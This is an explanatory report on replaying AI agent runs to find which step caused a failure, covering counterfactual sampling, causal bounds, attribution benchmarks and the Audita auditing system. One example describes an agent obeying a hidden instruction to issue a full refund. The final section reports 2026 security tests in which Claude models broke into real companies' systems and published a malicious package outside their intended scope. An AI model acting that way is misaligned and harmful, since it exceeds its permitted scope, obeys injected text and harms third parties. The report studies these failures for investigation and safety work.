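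Replay applies the but-for test to a working system, so it fails where that test fails. In the blocked-order case, a replay without the model's order lets the clinician's order through, and the child still receives an overdose. To apply Halpern's modified definition, the investigator must also make the replayed pharmacy refuse the clinician's order, as it did during the incident. Canale and Soulis had 13 AI models propose single corrections for 62 failed runs, and 5 of the runs still failed under every proposed correction. They point out that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

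A correction can also succeed somewhere other than where the trouble began. If an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or making it refund the right amount can rescue the run. Canale and Soulis count either as a valid repair, and say that their score is not enough to explain why agents fail.

The investigator also has to choose between changing the world and changing the model's record of it. If the model had already sent a wrong order, and the investigator deletes it from the model's history but leaves it in the pharmacy's queue, the model faces a situation that could not have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp advise either restoring the state from before the mistake, to measure its whole effect, or editing the history and the world together.

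### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents open-source software that automates this procedure. The software treats a run as a structural causal model. At each step, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the messages so far determine the probabilities of the agent's next action, and the environment then returns a result. The user supplies a rule that scores the final outcome from 0 to 1. The software offers five interventions.

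| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | In the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Only the random draw: the same model decides again | Draw the model's response to the prompt again |
| Action | The agent's action | Make the model query the weight |
| Observation | The result that a tool returned | Have the record return 12 kilograms |
| Context | The history that the model sees | Remove the instruction not to ask questions |
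| Policy | The model itself, from that step on | Let the previous version take over |

Resampling a step changes nothing about the system, so it measures how much the outcome depended on which action was drawn at that step. Shah uses it to look for the decisive step. The software keeps every earlier action as it was, redraws the step, continues the run many times and estimates, with a confidence interval, how much less often the bad outcome follows.

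Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the refund, pays it and sends the customer a polite message. Suppose the agent would make the wrong decision 40% of the time if it decided again, and the other three steps are routine.

| Step redrawn | Wrong refund afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
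| Look up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The harmless lookup seems to matter as much as the decision because redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision. The run continues live after the redrawn step, so any early step can seem to have an effect that comes from a later one.

Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. Here it is the decision, the last point at which deciding again could have rescued the run. In a test on an artificial three-step run designed so that the middle step was decisive, the rule found the middle step.

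The rule has a weakness that the test could not reveal. If the agent has a 2% chance of refusing at the step where it issues the refund, 50 replays will probably not distinguish that chance from zero, but 5,000 will. The rule then moves the point of commitment to the later step only because the investigator ran more replays. Setting a minimum effect size before running the replays would prevent this.

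A single point of commitment is also misleading when two steps cause a failure together. Shah built an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure drops from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second leaves a 30% chance of failure, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the whole failure, and the rule would select only the later step.

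For such cases, the software estimates Shapley values. A step "joins" when the software keeps it as it actually happened, and the software redraws the steps that have not joined.

| Steps held as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Either one alone | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Redrawing one of the two steps lowers the chance of failure by 0.21, and redrawing the other as well lowers it by a further 0.70. This holds in either order, so each step's true share is the average, 0.455. The software sampled random orders and estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. The three estimates add up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. The remaining 0.09 is the chance that the run would have failed even with both steps redrawn.

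These are good results on very easy problems. Shah validated the method only on artificial runs, demonstrated it with imitation tools, and excluded real tools that have side effects.

### How often, or this time?

Resampling shows how often harm follows from a given state. The child's family may instead want to know whether this overdose would have happened without the instruction if everything else, including chance, had been the same. The figures of 80% and 30% do not show this, because this child's case might be one of those in which the model would have accepted the weight anyway.

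Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between interventional and counterfactual results with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue. With fresh random draws, it generates a thank-you to the user for asking. This is an interventional result, about what tends to follow a change. With the random draws from the original run, it generates a sentence calling purple the colour of lavender, which keeps the form of the original answer. This is a counterfactual result, about what would have followed on that occasion.

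Computing a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise, meaning the chance events behind what happened.
2. Intervene on the suspected cause.
3. Predict the outcome with the same noise.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, and a sampler picks one. The Gumbel-max method makes the sampler's noise explicit by adding a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the highest total:

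token = the t with the largest value of log(probability of t) + noise of t

If the noise comes from a standard Gumbel distribution, the method picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. Software can store the random-number generator's state at each token and later rebuild the noise from that state.

To apply this to the overdose, suppose the model makes a single choice between accepting the weight and querying it. It accepts with probability 0.8 under the instruction and 0.3 without it. The table shows two possible draws of the noise, and in each case the model chooses the option with the higher total.

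| Noise for accept, query | Totals with the instruction | Totals without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 | 0.28, −1.41: accepts | −0.70, −0.16: queries |
| 2.0, 0.2 | 1.78, −1.41: accepts | 0.80, −0.16: accepts |

The model accepts the weight under both draws, so the two incidents would look identical. Removing the instruction would have prevented only the incident in the upper row.

If nobody stored the random number generator's state, an investigator can infer noise consistent with the text the model produced, using an algorithm described in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). Many draws of noise would fit the same text, so the investigator gets a probability rather than a definite answer. Different models can also be run on the same noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) does this with a small and a larger version of Llama,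 and an investigator could compare a model with its predecessor in the same way.

### The assumption behind the noise

The Gumbel-max method relies on an assumption called counterfactual stability: a change can cause another token to replace the original only if it increases that token's probability relative to the original token's. For example, if the model accepted the weight when the odds of accepting were 60 to 40, and a change makes them 70 to 30, the model must still accept.

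Token probabilities alone do not imply stability. Two samplers can give each token the same probability and still differ in what would have happened on a particular occasion. If the vendor's software samples by Gumbel-max, stability is a property of that software; otherwise, it is an assumption the investigator chooses to make. Chatzi and colleagues report Haugh and Singal's objection that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application and needs support from knowledge of the subject. Common settings that exclude unlikely tokens can also break stability.

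In experiments with two small open models, Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in each of 4,000 answers and regenerated the rest. Answers that reused the original noise stayed closer to the originals than answers with fresh noise. But this closeness is not evidence that the counterfactual is true, because stability favours the original tokens by design. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that these counterfactuals always make the observed token more likely. In the overdose, knowing that the model accepted the weight raises its chance of accepting without the instruction from 30% to 37.5%.

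The method is also harder to apply to long texts because it assigns noise by token position. If the changed text is one token longer, every later token gets noise that originally belonged to a different token. Shah leaves shared noise out of Causal Agent Replay, noting that it is hard to arrange once the contexts have diverged.

### The probability of necessity

Without an assumption about the noise, replays can still put limits on the answer. The probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the action, given that both did happen. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the tightest limits that frequencies allow. If harm follows with probability p when the action is present and q when it is absent:

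max(0, p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.3, the probability of necessity lies between 0.5/0.8 and 0.7/0.8, or between 0.625 and 0.875.

The limits arise because the overdose frequencies don't determine how many patterns of chance events lead to an overdose both with and without the instruction. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely patterns, 80 lead to an overdose with the instruction and 30 do without it. If all 30 are among the 80, removing the instruction prevents 50 of the 80 overdoses, a proportion of 0.625. But up to 20 of the 30 could be patterns that were safe with the instruction. If 20 are, only 10 are among the 80, and removing the instruction prevents 70 of the 80 overdoses, a proportion of 0.875.

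The higher figure can be right only if the instruction prevented some overdoses, perhaps because a clinician's hurried reply to a question would have introduced a new error. If we assume that the instruction never prevents an overdose, which is called monotonicity, the answer is exactly 0.625, the lower limit. The Gumbel-max method also gives 0.625, because it assumes stability, which implies monotonicity when there are only two options. Its apparent reconstruction of what would have happened therefore depends, in this case, on that assumption.

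These limits assume no confounding, meaning that nothing affects both whether the action occurs and whether harm follows. Ordinary hospital records could easily violate this assumption, for example if only the busiest wards used the instruction. In the replays, the investigator decides when the instruction is present, so the assumption holds, provided the replays represent the incident.

More replays will make the 80% and 30% estimates more precise but won't narrow the gap between the limits. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) stresses that even the most extensive data on the general effects of causes leave this uncertainty. Better records can reduce it. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) show in *The Probability of Causation* that information about the internal workings of the process narrows the limits.

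Suppose the model consults a growth chart, and the lookup times out half the time.

| Growth chart | Overdose with the instruction | Overdose without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times out | 95% | 5% | 0.95 to 1 |
| Loads | 65% | 55% | 0.15 to 0.69 |
| Not recorded | 80% | 30% | 0.625 to 0.875 |

Investigators can learn more from one line in a log than from thousands of extra replays. If the log shows that the chart timed out during the incident, the instruction almost certainly made the difference, but if the chart loaded, it may well not have.

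### Why replays drift from the original

All of this assumes that the replay starts from the right state and behaves as the original system would. Several things can prevent that.

A hosted model may give different answers to identical requests even at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most probable token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of a result. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect that order. The change usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can alter which one is picked, and the rest of the text may then differ.

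Vendors also update and retire hosted models, so replaying the child's prompt may test a successor rather than the model involved in the incident. Canale and Soulis note that users can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but not of other models.

Tools change as well. Luan and colleagues ran agents on web tasks at temperature 0 and repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. To make replay more reliable, their software feeds the agents the recorded model and tool responses up to the change being tested, and stops if a request differs from the recorded one. This reproduced known failures 81% of the time, compared with 68% when starting from the beginning. The gain was about 10 percentage points when two or three recorded steps came before the failure, and about 26 with nine or more.

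Once a replay changes a step, the recorded responses may no longer apply, and live services may respond differently than before. In one replay, Wikipedia's interface refused a request that it had answered in the original run. In the overdose case, if the replayed model orders 120 milligrams instead of 1,200, the record has no pharmacy reply to that order, and nobody should send it to the real pharmacy to get one. The investigator needs a simulated pharmacy, whose behaviour becomes another assumption. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds that a text history cannot reconstruct hidden state, irreversible operations or changing outside services, which require snapshots and random seeds.

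A careful check can miss hidden state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing AI agents. They accepted a replay only if its printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original. An ordinary reconstruction passed for 42 runs, and one that reset the random-number generator before every step passed for 68. Most of the difference was trivial, such as a different expiry time in a login message. When they compared only the databases and test results, the ordinary reconstruction passed for 66 runs and the one with resets passed for 70.

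But Liu and Lu also found two replays of the same run that passed every check and still behaved differently afterwards. The agent had logged in many times. One replay had created 20 different login tokens (codes that prove a user has logged in), while the other had created the same token each time. This difference did not appear in the output or the database. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in both replays. It logged out with the current token, then tried to change a playlist with the first one. This worked in the replay with 20 tokens. In the other, the logout had cancelled the only token, so the app refused the change.

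People are the hardest part of an incident to replay. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took recorded conversations, replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model continue with the user's later messages unchanged. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the final score. This method doesn't capture what the user would have said differently, and some of the later messages may respond to the reply that was removed. The effects were also unstable. When Li, Li and colleagues re-ran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more at temperature 0, only 43 had effects in the same direction in all three runs.

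In the hospital case, if the model queries the patient's weight during a replay, the replay has to stop there because the clinician never answered such a query in the original incident. The investigator could put the same query to other clinicians and count how many correct the weight, but knowing how clinicians tend to respond wouldn't establish what this one would have done.

### Certifying a replay

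Copies restored from the same snapshot can agree with one another and still differ from the live run, so the common practice of comparing them is not enough to check a replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points but differed from the live run at 9 or 20 of them, depending on how often tools failed. Every copy lacked the random-number generator's position, and comparing copies cannot reveal something missing from all of them. A state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning matched the live run at all 24 points.

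Checking only the final result would not have revealed the mismatch either, because the scripted agent retried each tool until it worked and so got the same final grade in every run. A script can't show how much such a mismatch would change an AI model's decisions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose that anyone who blames an agent's failure on its history should publish a replay certificate. This is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run, with nothing edited, under a fixed way of continuing. The reference can be the live run or a separate rebuild. The investigator sets the required rate in advance and counts the restorations that failed. What has to agree depends on the claim:

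| Claim | What the certificate must show |
|---|---|
| This overdose would have been avoided with the same chance events | Restored runs match the reference step by step, with the same randomness |
| Overdoses are less frequent without the instruction | Restored and live runs have the same outcome frequencies, within a stated margin |

The certificate should also include a test of the check itself. In the paper's test, the check caught all 45 changes planted in stored fields, though such a test cannot detect anything the snapshot omits. None of the replay methods the paper reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay, reports the agreement rate needed to support its claims.

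The proposal is sensible, but an incident offers only one live run, which isn't enough to show how often each outcome occurs. The hospital would have to certify the method on other recorded drafts and assume that it works equally well on the child's. The login tokens suggest that the certificate must also cover the kind of action the investigator intends to try. A replay that matches the original while the agent reads records may stop matching once the agent starts placing orders.

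### Making the model repeatable

Engineers can remove the batch effect by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size, though this usually slows the model down. Serving one request at a time also avoids it. Shah found that a local model run one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly, and cites work by Thinking Machines Lab on the causes of the variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed and found that none of four answers from a hosted model matched the original, while all 34 from a server they controlled did. The samples are small, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell why the hosted model's answers differed.

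A vendor could therefore offer investigators a private copy of the model that gives the same answer on every run. If the original draft came from a shared server, though, that answer may differ from the draft, just as the restored snapshots agreed with one another but not with the live run. Investigators can reproduce the draft only if the live service was also repeatable and stored its seeds.

A trivial change to the prompt can alter the outcome of a replay, even when the chance events are held fixed. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the original noise, the story began in the same way, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love. The wording of a replacement instruction might also affect the outcome. The hospital's investigator should therefore write ten versions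 of the prompt that allow questions, replay each with the original chance events, and report how many lead the model to query the weight.

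## How accurately can the responsible step be found?

A replay is only useful if the investigator picks the right step to change. That was easy for the child's prescription, which the model drafted in a single step, but an AI agent's run can be much longer. In Canale and Soulis's simulated back office, the failed runs averaged 66 steps, and the longest had 152. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent or step in a run "failure attribution". They usually start by having a language model, known as a judge, read the log.

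### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work builds on. It consists of 184 logs in which a team of AI agents failed a task. A judge has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting that step and letting the run continue would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Human annotators chose the correct answers by applying this definition to the logs, without replaying the runs.

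The judges read each log all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half they thought contained the error. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, while some methods did worse than guessing.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Du and Chen ran the three formats on the same logs with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and found the right step in 26% to 34% of the logs. That model is no newer than the benchmark, so some of the improvement probably comes from the set-up. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% for the best method tested on 126 of the runs, where guessing would score 12%.

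A score also depends on what counts as the right answer. Suppose we treat the overdose as a run with three steps: the clinician enters the wrong weight, the model drafts the overdose, and the pharmacist approves it. Correcting any one of them would have kept the child safe. Under the Who&When definition, the clinician's entry is the decisive error because it came first.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake but missed it, the decisive step is where that agent missed it. Here, that step is the pharmacist's approval. A judge that blamed the AI model would therefore be marked wrong on both benchmarks, even though the model's failure to query the weight, like the other two errors, passes the but-for test.

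People applying the TraceElephant rule don't always agree on the answer either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' first independent labels scored 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the responsible step. The annotators settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

### Current scores

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with three recent models used as judges, each reading one step at a time. The ReCast method feeds the log to Qwen3.5-27B and passes the model's internal activations at each step to a small trained network, which picks the step most likely to be the decisive error. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the right step.

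| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Guessing | Qwen3.5-27B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated teams | Natural | 16 | 32 | 30 | 32 | 45 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted teams | Natural | 6 | 17 | 21 | 19 | 33 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Natural | 13 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 36 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Natural | 6 | 19 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
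| AFTraj | Two-thirds planted | 11 | 52 | 54 | 54 | 84 |
| Who&When Pro | Planted | 26 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 91 |

Every method finds the right step less than half the time on failures that agents produced by themselves. How a model is given the log can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Luna scores 64% on Who&When Pro, but 33% when it reads the whole log at once.

Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. On TraceElephant, which includes the full inputs, an AI agent that could search the trace and knew the correct answer to the task named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its step accuracy fell to 17%. Investigators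 at a hospital that logs only the model's drafts would also have to work without the inputs.

### Planted faults are easier to find

The high scores at the bottom of the table come from failures that researchers caused on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 of them. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one error, and lets the run continue to failure. The position of the error is therefore certain, which is an advantage over human labels.

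An error planted in a run can leave traces that a natural one would not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces in 311 Who&When Pro runs by an agent that plays text games. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be put in place, although an earlier step records that the book wasn't there. Spotting this mistake should require comparing the two steps. Yet a simple word-counting classifier that saw each step in isolation found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56% to 59%. In 310 of the runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning located the error without using the content of the text.

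Xu and Gao then trained small judges on these runs, and the judges scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while judges without special training lost at most 9. This is good evidence that the trained judges had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped rather than to find a mistake. ReCast's 91% might depend on similar traces, since its network trained on other runs from the same benchmark, but Xu and Gao did not test it.

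AFTraj shows that the ranking of methods can depend on the mix of planted and natural failures in the test set. A classifier that uses only the text of the current step found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall because 108 of the 163 failures were planted. The kind of task may explain part of the difference between planted and natural results, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other tasks.

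Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs, then checked whether a rule based only on how they had edited the runs could find them. The rule found every fault in one set, so they stopped treating that set as evidence of how well a method finds faults. Canale and Soulis cite a related finding that always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks, but is close to chance on failures where a replay can confirm which step was decisive.

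### Testing the suspected step

Intervention can help by producing better examples for training a judge or by testing a judge's guess about a particular failure.

*AgenTracer* (2025) trains a small model to find the responsible step in new logs without replaying the runs. The training data consists of more than 2,000 labelled failures, produced partly by correcting steps in failed runs and replaying them, and partly by planting faults. *AgenTracer* reports that the model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Jin and colleagues give its step accuracy as 37% on the algorithm-generated teams and 21% on the hand-crafted ones, close to what general-purpose judges now achieve.

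DoVer, a debugging tool for teams of agents, tests guesses about a particular failure. According to *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), it divides the log wherever the agents revised their plan and has a language model suggest what went wrong. It then edits the plan or a message at that point and resumes from a saved checkpoint. If the run still fails, an investigator can discard the guess. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) reports that DoVer accepts an edit that succeeds in two of three replays. This is a fairly low bar, because if an agent would succeed in 30% of replays with no correction, a useless edit would pass about 22% of the time.

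CausalFlow, Bonagiri and colleagues' method, tries correcting each step instead of guessing the responsible one from the log. A language model writes three small corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). However, it re-executed runs on only one of the four benchmarks, a set of programming problems, where it repaired 41.2%. On the other three, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked. CausalFlow also requires the agent to write its steps in a fixed structure, which lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 88.1% to 75.0% before the repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

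Investigators should replay the run with the model involved in the incident rather than rely on a prediction, because a correction that would have prevented one model's failure may not prevent another's. *Repairs for Whom?* cites evidence that a stronger model's values for individual steps moved in the same direction as a weaker model's actual results only 66–72% of the time.

Chen and colleagues measured how much replay improved accuracy over reading alone. Their judge proposed candidate steps, then re-ran the system from those points with a changed input. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra work. But answers were still scored against the annotators' labels, so finding a different correction that worked did not count as a success.

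Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by scoring the correction itself. The score is the correction's gain in success rate over a placebo that replays the original action. The best of the 13 models they tested, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. The shortcut of intervening at the last step doesn't work here, since forcing a strong model to do so lowered its score by 17.1 points.

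Judges do better on a simpler question. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that decides whether a coding agent failed through its own error or because the task was defective. The best version, which could run the code and tests itself, had an agreement with people of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for agreement among the people themselves.

### How Audita works

All of these methods except CausalFlow look for one step, and none of them considers what each agent was supposed to do. Audita, Du and Chen's auditing system, does both things differently: it can assign responsibility to several parties, and it compares their conduct with their duties. It works in six stages:

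1. **Record.** Each agent signs every message it sends, cites the messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. Audita sorts the messages into those that pass its checks, those that fail and those that are missing.
2. **Trace.** The operator defines the harm, such as "the child received more than the safe dose". Audita follows the citations back from the harm to every message that could have led to it.
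3. **Check for production.** Audita drops any command whose intended effect did not happen or did not carry through to the harm.
4. **Grade.** It applies Halpern's modified definition to the remaining messages. A message's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed, and an agent gets the highest degree of any of its messages.
5. **Replay.** It removes each proposed cause, re-runs the events, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.
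6. **Compare with duties.** It reports which duties each agent had and which it breached, separately from what it caused.

In the blocked-order case, stage 3 eliminates the clinician's order because the pharmacy never dispensed it. In the two-dose case, both orders remain, and each gets a degree of 1/2. An omission can also be a cause, because Audita has a variable for each action that a duty required but nobody took.

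Separating cause from breach protects innocent agents from being framed. An agent with a valid signing key can follow the rule "if the victim sends its usual message, do harm and cite it; otherwise behave well". The victim's message is then a but-for cause of the harm. Du and Chen ran attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents. The victim got a degree of responsibility of 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable because it had breached no duty.

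### What Audita achieved

The main test used a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. One model planned, three solved the problem, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults and measured how far each method's reported degrees of responsibility were from the true ones.

| Method | Responsibility error (lower is better) |
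|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, knowing the correct answer to each problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, not knowing the answers | 0.159 |

The difference between the last two rows is well within the variation between problem sets. Without its duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, so its advantage in this test came from the duties.

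In nearly all the harmful cases, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator failed in its duty to prevent the wrong result. Du and Chen report that 95–98% were joint failures of this kind, though their counts for the three problem sets (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91–98%. A method that names only one responsible agent will therefore miss another in almost every harmful case. But one agent in this team had a duty that covered the others' mistakes, so we can't infer from these results how common joint failures are elsewhere.

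Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents with patterns drawn from 42 public accident records. The patterns include overdetermination, preemption and omission. Audita recovered the exact degrees of responsibility in every pattern. In 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, it assigned no blame, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer. In another test, a worker was hurt because one party had not issued a required halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the silent party as a candidate.

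Audita's verdicts depend heavily on the duties it is given. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. In the overdose, the unchecked approval is a breach if the pharmacist must check every draft, but not if the pharmacist must check only the drafts that the software flags. The approval is a cause of the overdose under either rule. An auditor should therefore publish the duty standard with the verdict, and the parties should agree on it before an incident.

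### What no record can settle

Du and Chen consider standards of duty that judge an agent only by its own messages and the inputs it received. They prove that if dutiful agents sometimes make mistakes, no such standard can both clear every agent that did its duty and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm.

For example, suppose a five-year-old weighs 15 kilograms, but the record lists 20 and nothing in it looks wrong. The model follows every rule and orders 200 milligrams instead of 150, which harms the child. The model did its duty and still made a harmful error, so no standard can both clear all dutiful conduct and catch every harmful error. To tell this order from a correct one, the auditor would need to know the right dose for this child, which means redoing the model's job with better information.

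The result nearly follows from the definitions, but it is useful in practice. Even if a vendor shows that its model complied with every duty, the model may still have given a wrong output or contributed to the harm.

### How far to trust the results

Audita's strongest results come from tests based on the same theory it uses. On CulpaBench, the correct degrees of responsibility come from the structure of each simulated incident, and in the mathematics test they follow Audita's own definition of responsibility and duties. A perfect score therefore shows that the software computes what it is meant to compute, but not that a court, an insurer or a safety investigator would divide responsibility the same way. A judge that must name one culprit also can't get a perfect score when the correct answer splits responsibility equally between two.

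The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks, because the main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is far behind the best models of 2026. A stronger judge might answer "NONE" more often. When the whole test ran on a smaller model, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

Audita's causal model treats each message as either present or absent, which suits a halt command better than a dose that is slightly too high. The computation doubles with each additional candidate cause and takes about a second with eight. Du and Chen acknowledge that their quantitative evidence comes from simulations, so it does not show how the method would handle a real pharmacist.

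Audita also loses its advantage when investigators can't replay the incident. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run, a text-only version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges, and found the right step in 32.1%, which is within the judges' range. An investigator who has only an ordinary log will probably get the step wrong more often than right with any of these methods.

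## What did replay show in the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real people and companies during security tests that should have harmed nobody. The investigators had more to work with than a hospital would. They had long logs that included the models' written reasoning, and they were allowed to re-run the models as often as they liked.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, which measures how good a model is at hacking. The model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag".

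### Four attacks through an open connection

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real third parties' systems. In each run, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
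| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name, and took its data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
| An internal research model | Lost its target, went looking for it and broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Lost its target and broke into a third party's machine | It used up its token budget |

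The people and systems around the models contributed in several ways:

- A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, left the machines connected to the internet.
- The prompts told the models that they had no internet access.
- The prompts did not say which systems were in scope.
- The safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.
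- The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, which left it with a task it could not finish.
- The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up when it lost its target, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried seven more times.

Some of these factors pass the but-for test without replay. A model without internet access can't attack anyone online. The log is also enough to show that a working exit command would have ended the Opus 4.6 run before the attack. Replay was necessary for the harder question of whether the models would have stopped if they had known more.

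### What made the models stop

Mythos 5 generally called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning. If that belief explained the attack, evidence that the surroundings were real should have stopped it. To test this, Anthropic resampled the model's next few steps from edited versions of the transcript. Another Claude model simulated the tools' responses, and an AI grader classified what happened.

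In replays of the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the model wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time. This rose to about 88% when there were signs that the target was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The model went on to act outside its sandbox (the closed test environment) in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs.

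A more explicit edit did stop the model from publishing the package by the original route in every replay. In this edit, a line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22% of these replays, the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

These results may mean that Mythos 5 was willing to act unless it was almost certain of doing real harm. Alternatively, the blunt line may have worked as an instruction, since a host that isn't a replica is plainly not part of the exercise. Anthropic's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which suggest different repairs.

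Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one more turn of its own, in 45% after two, in 40% after three, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started.

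The prompt had no scope rule, and in July Anthropic thought clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The fading reminder is a reason to doubt that, although a rule given at the start would have applied before any momentum built up. Anthropic later built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of those runs. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate would probably be lower in an ordinary exercise, but stating the scope clearly doesn't completely fix the problem.

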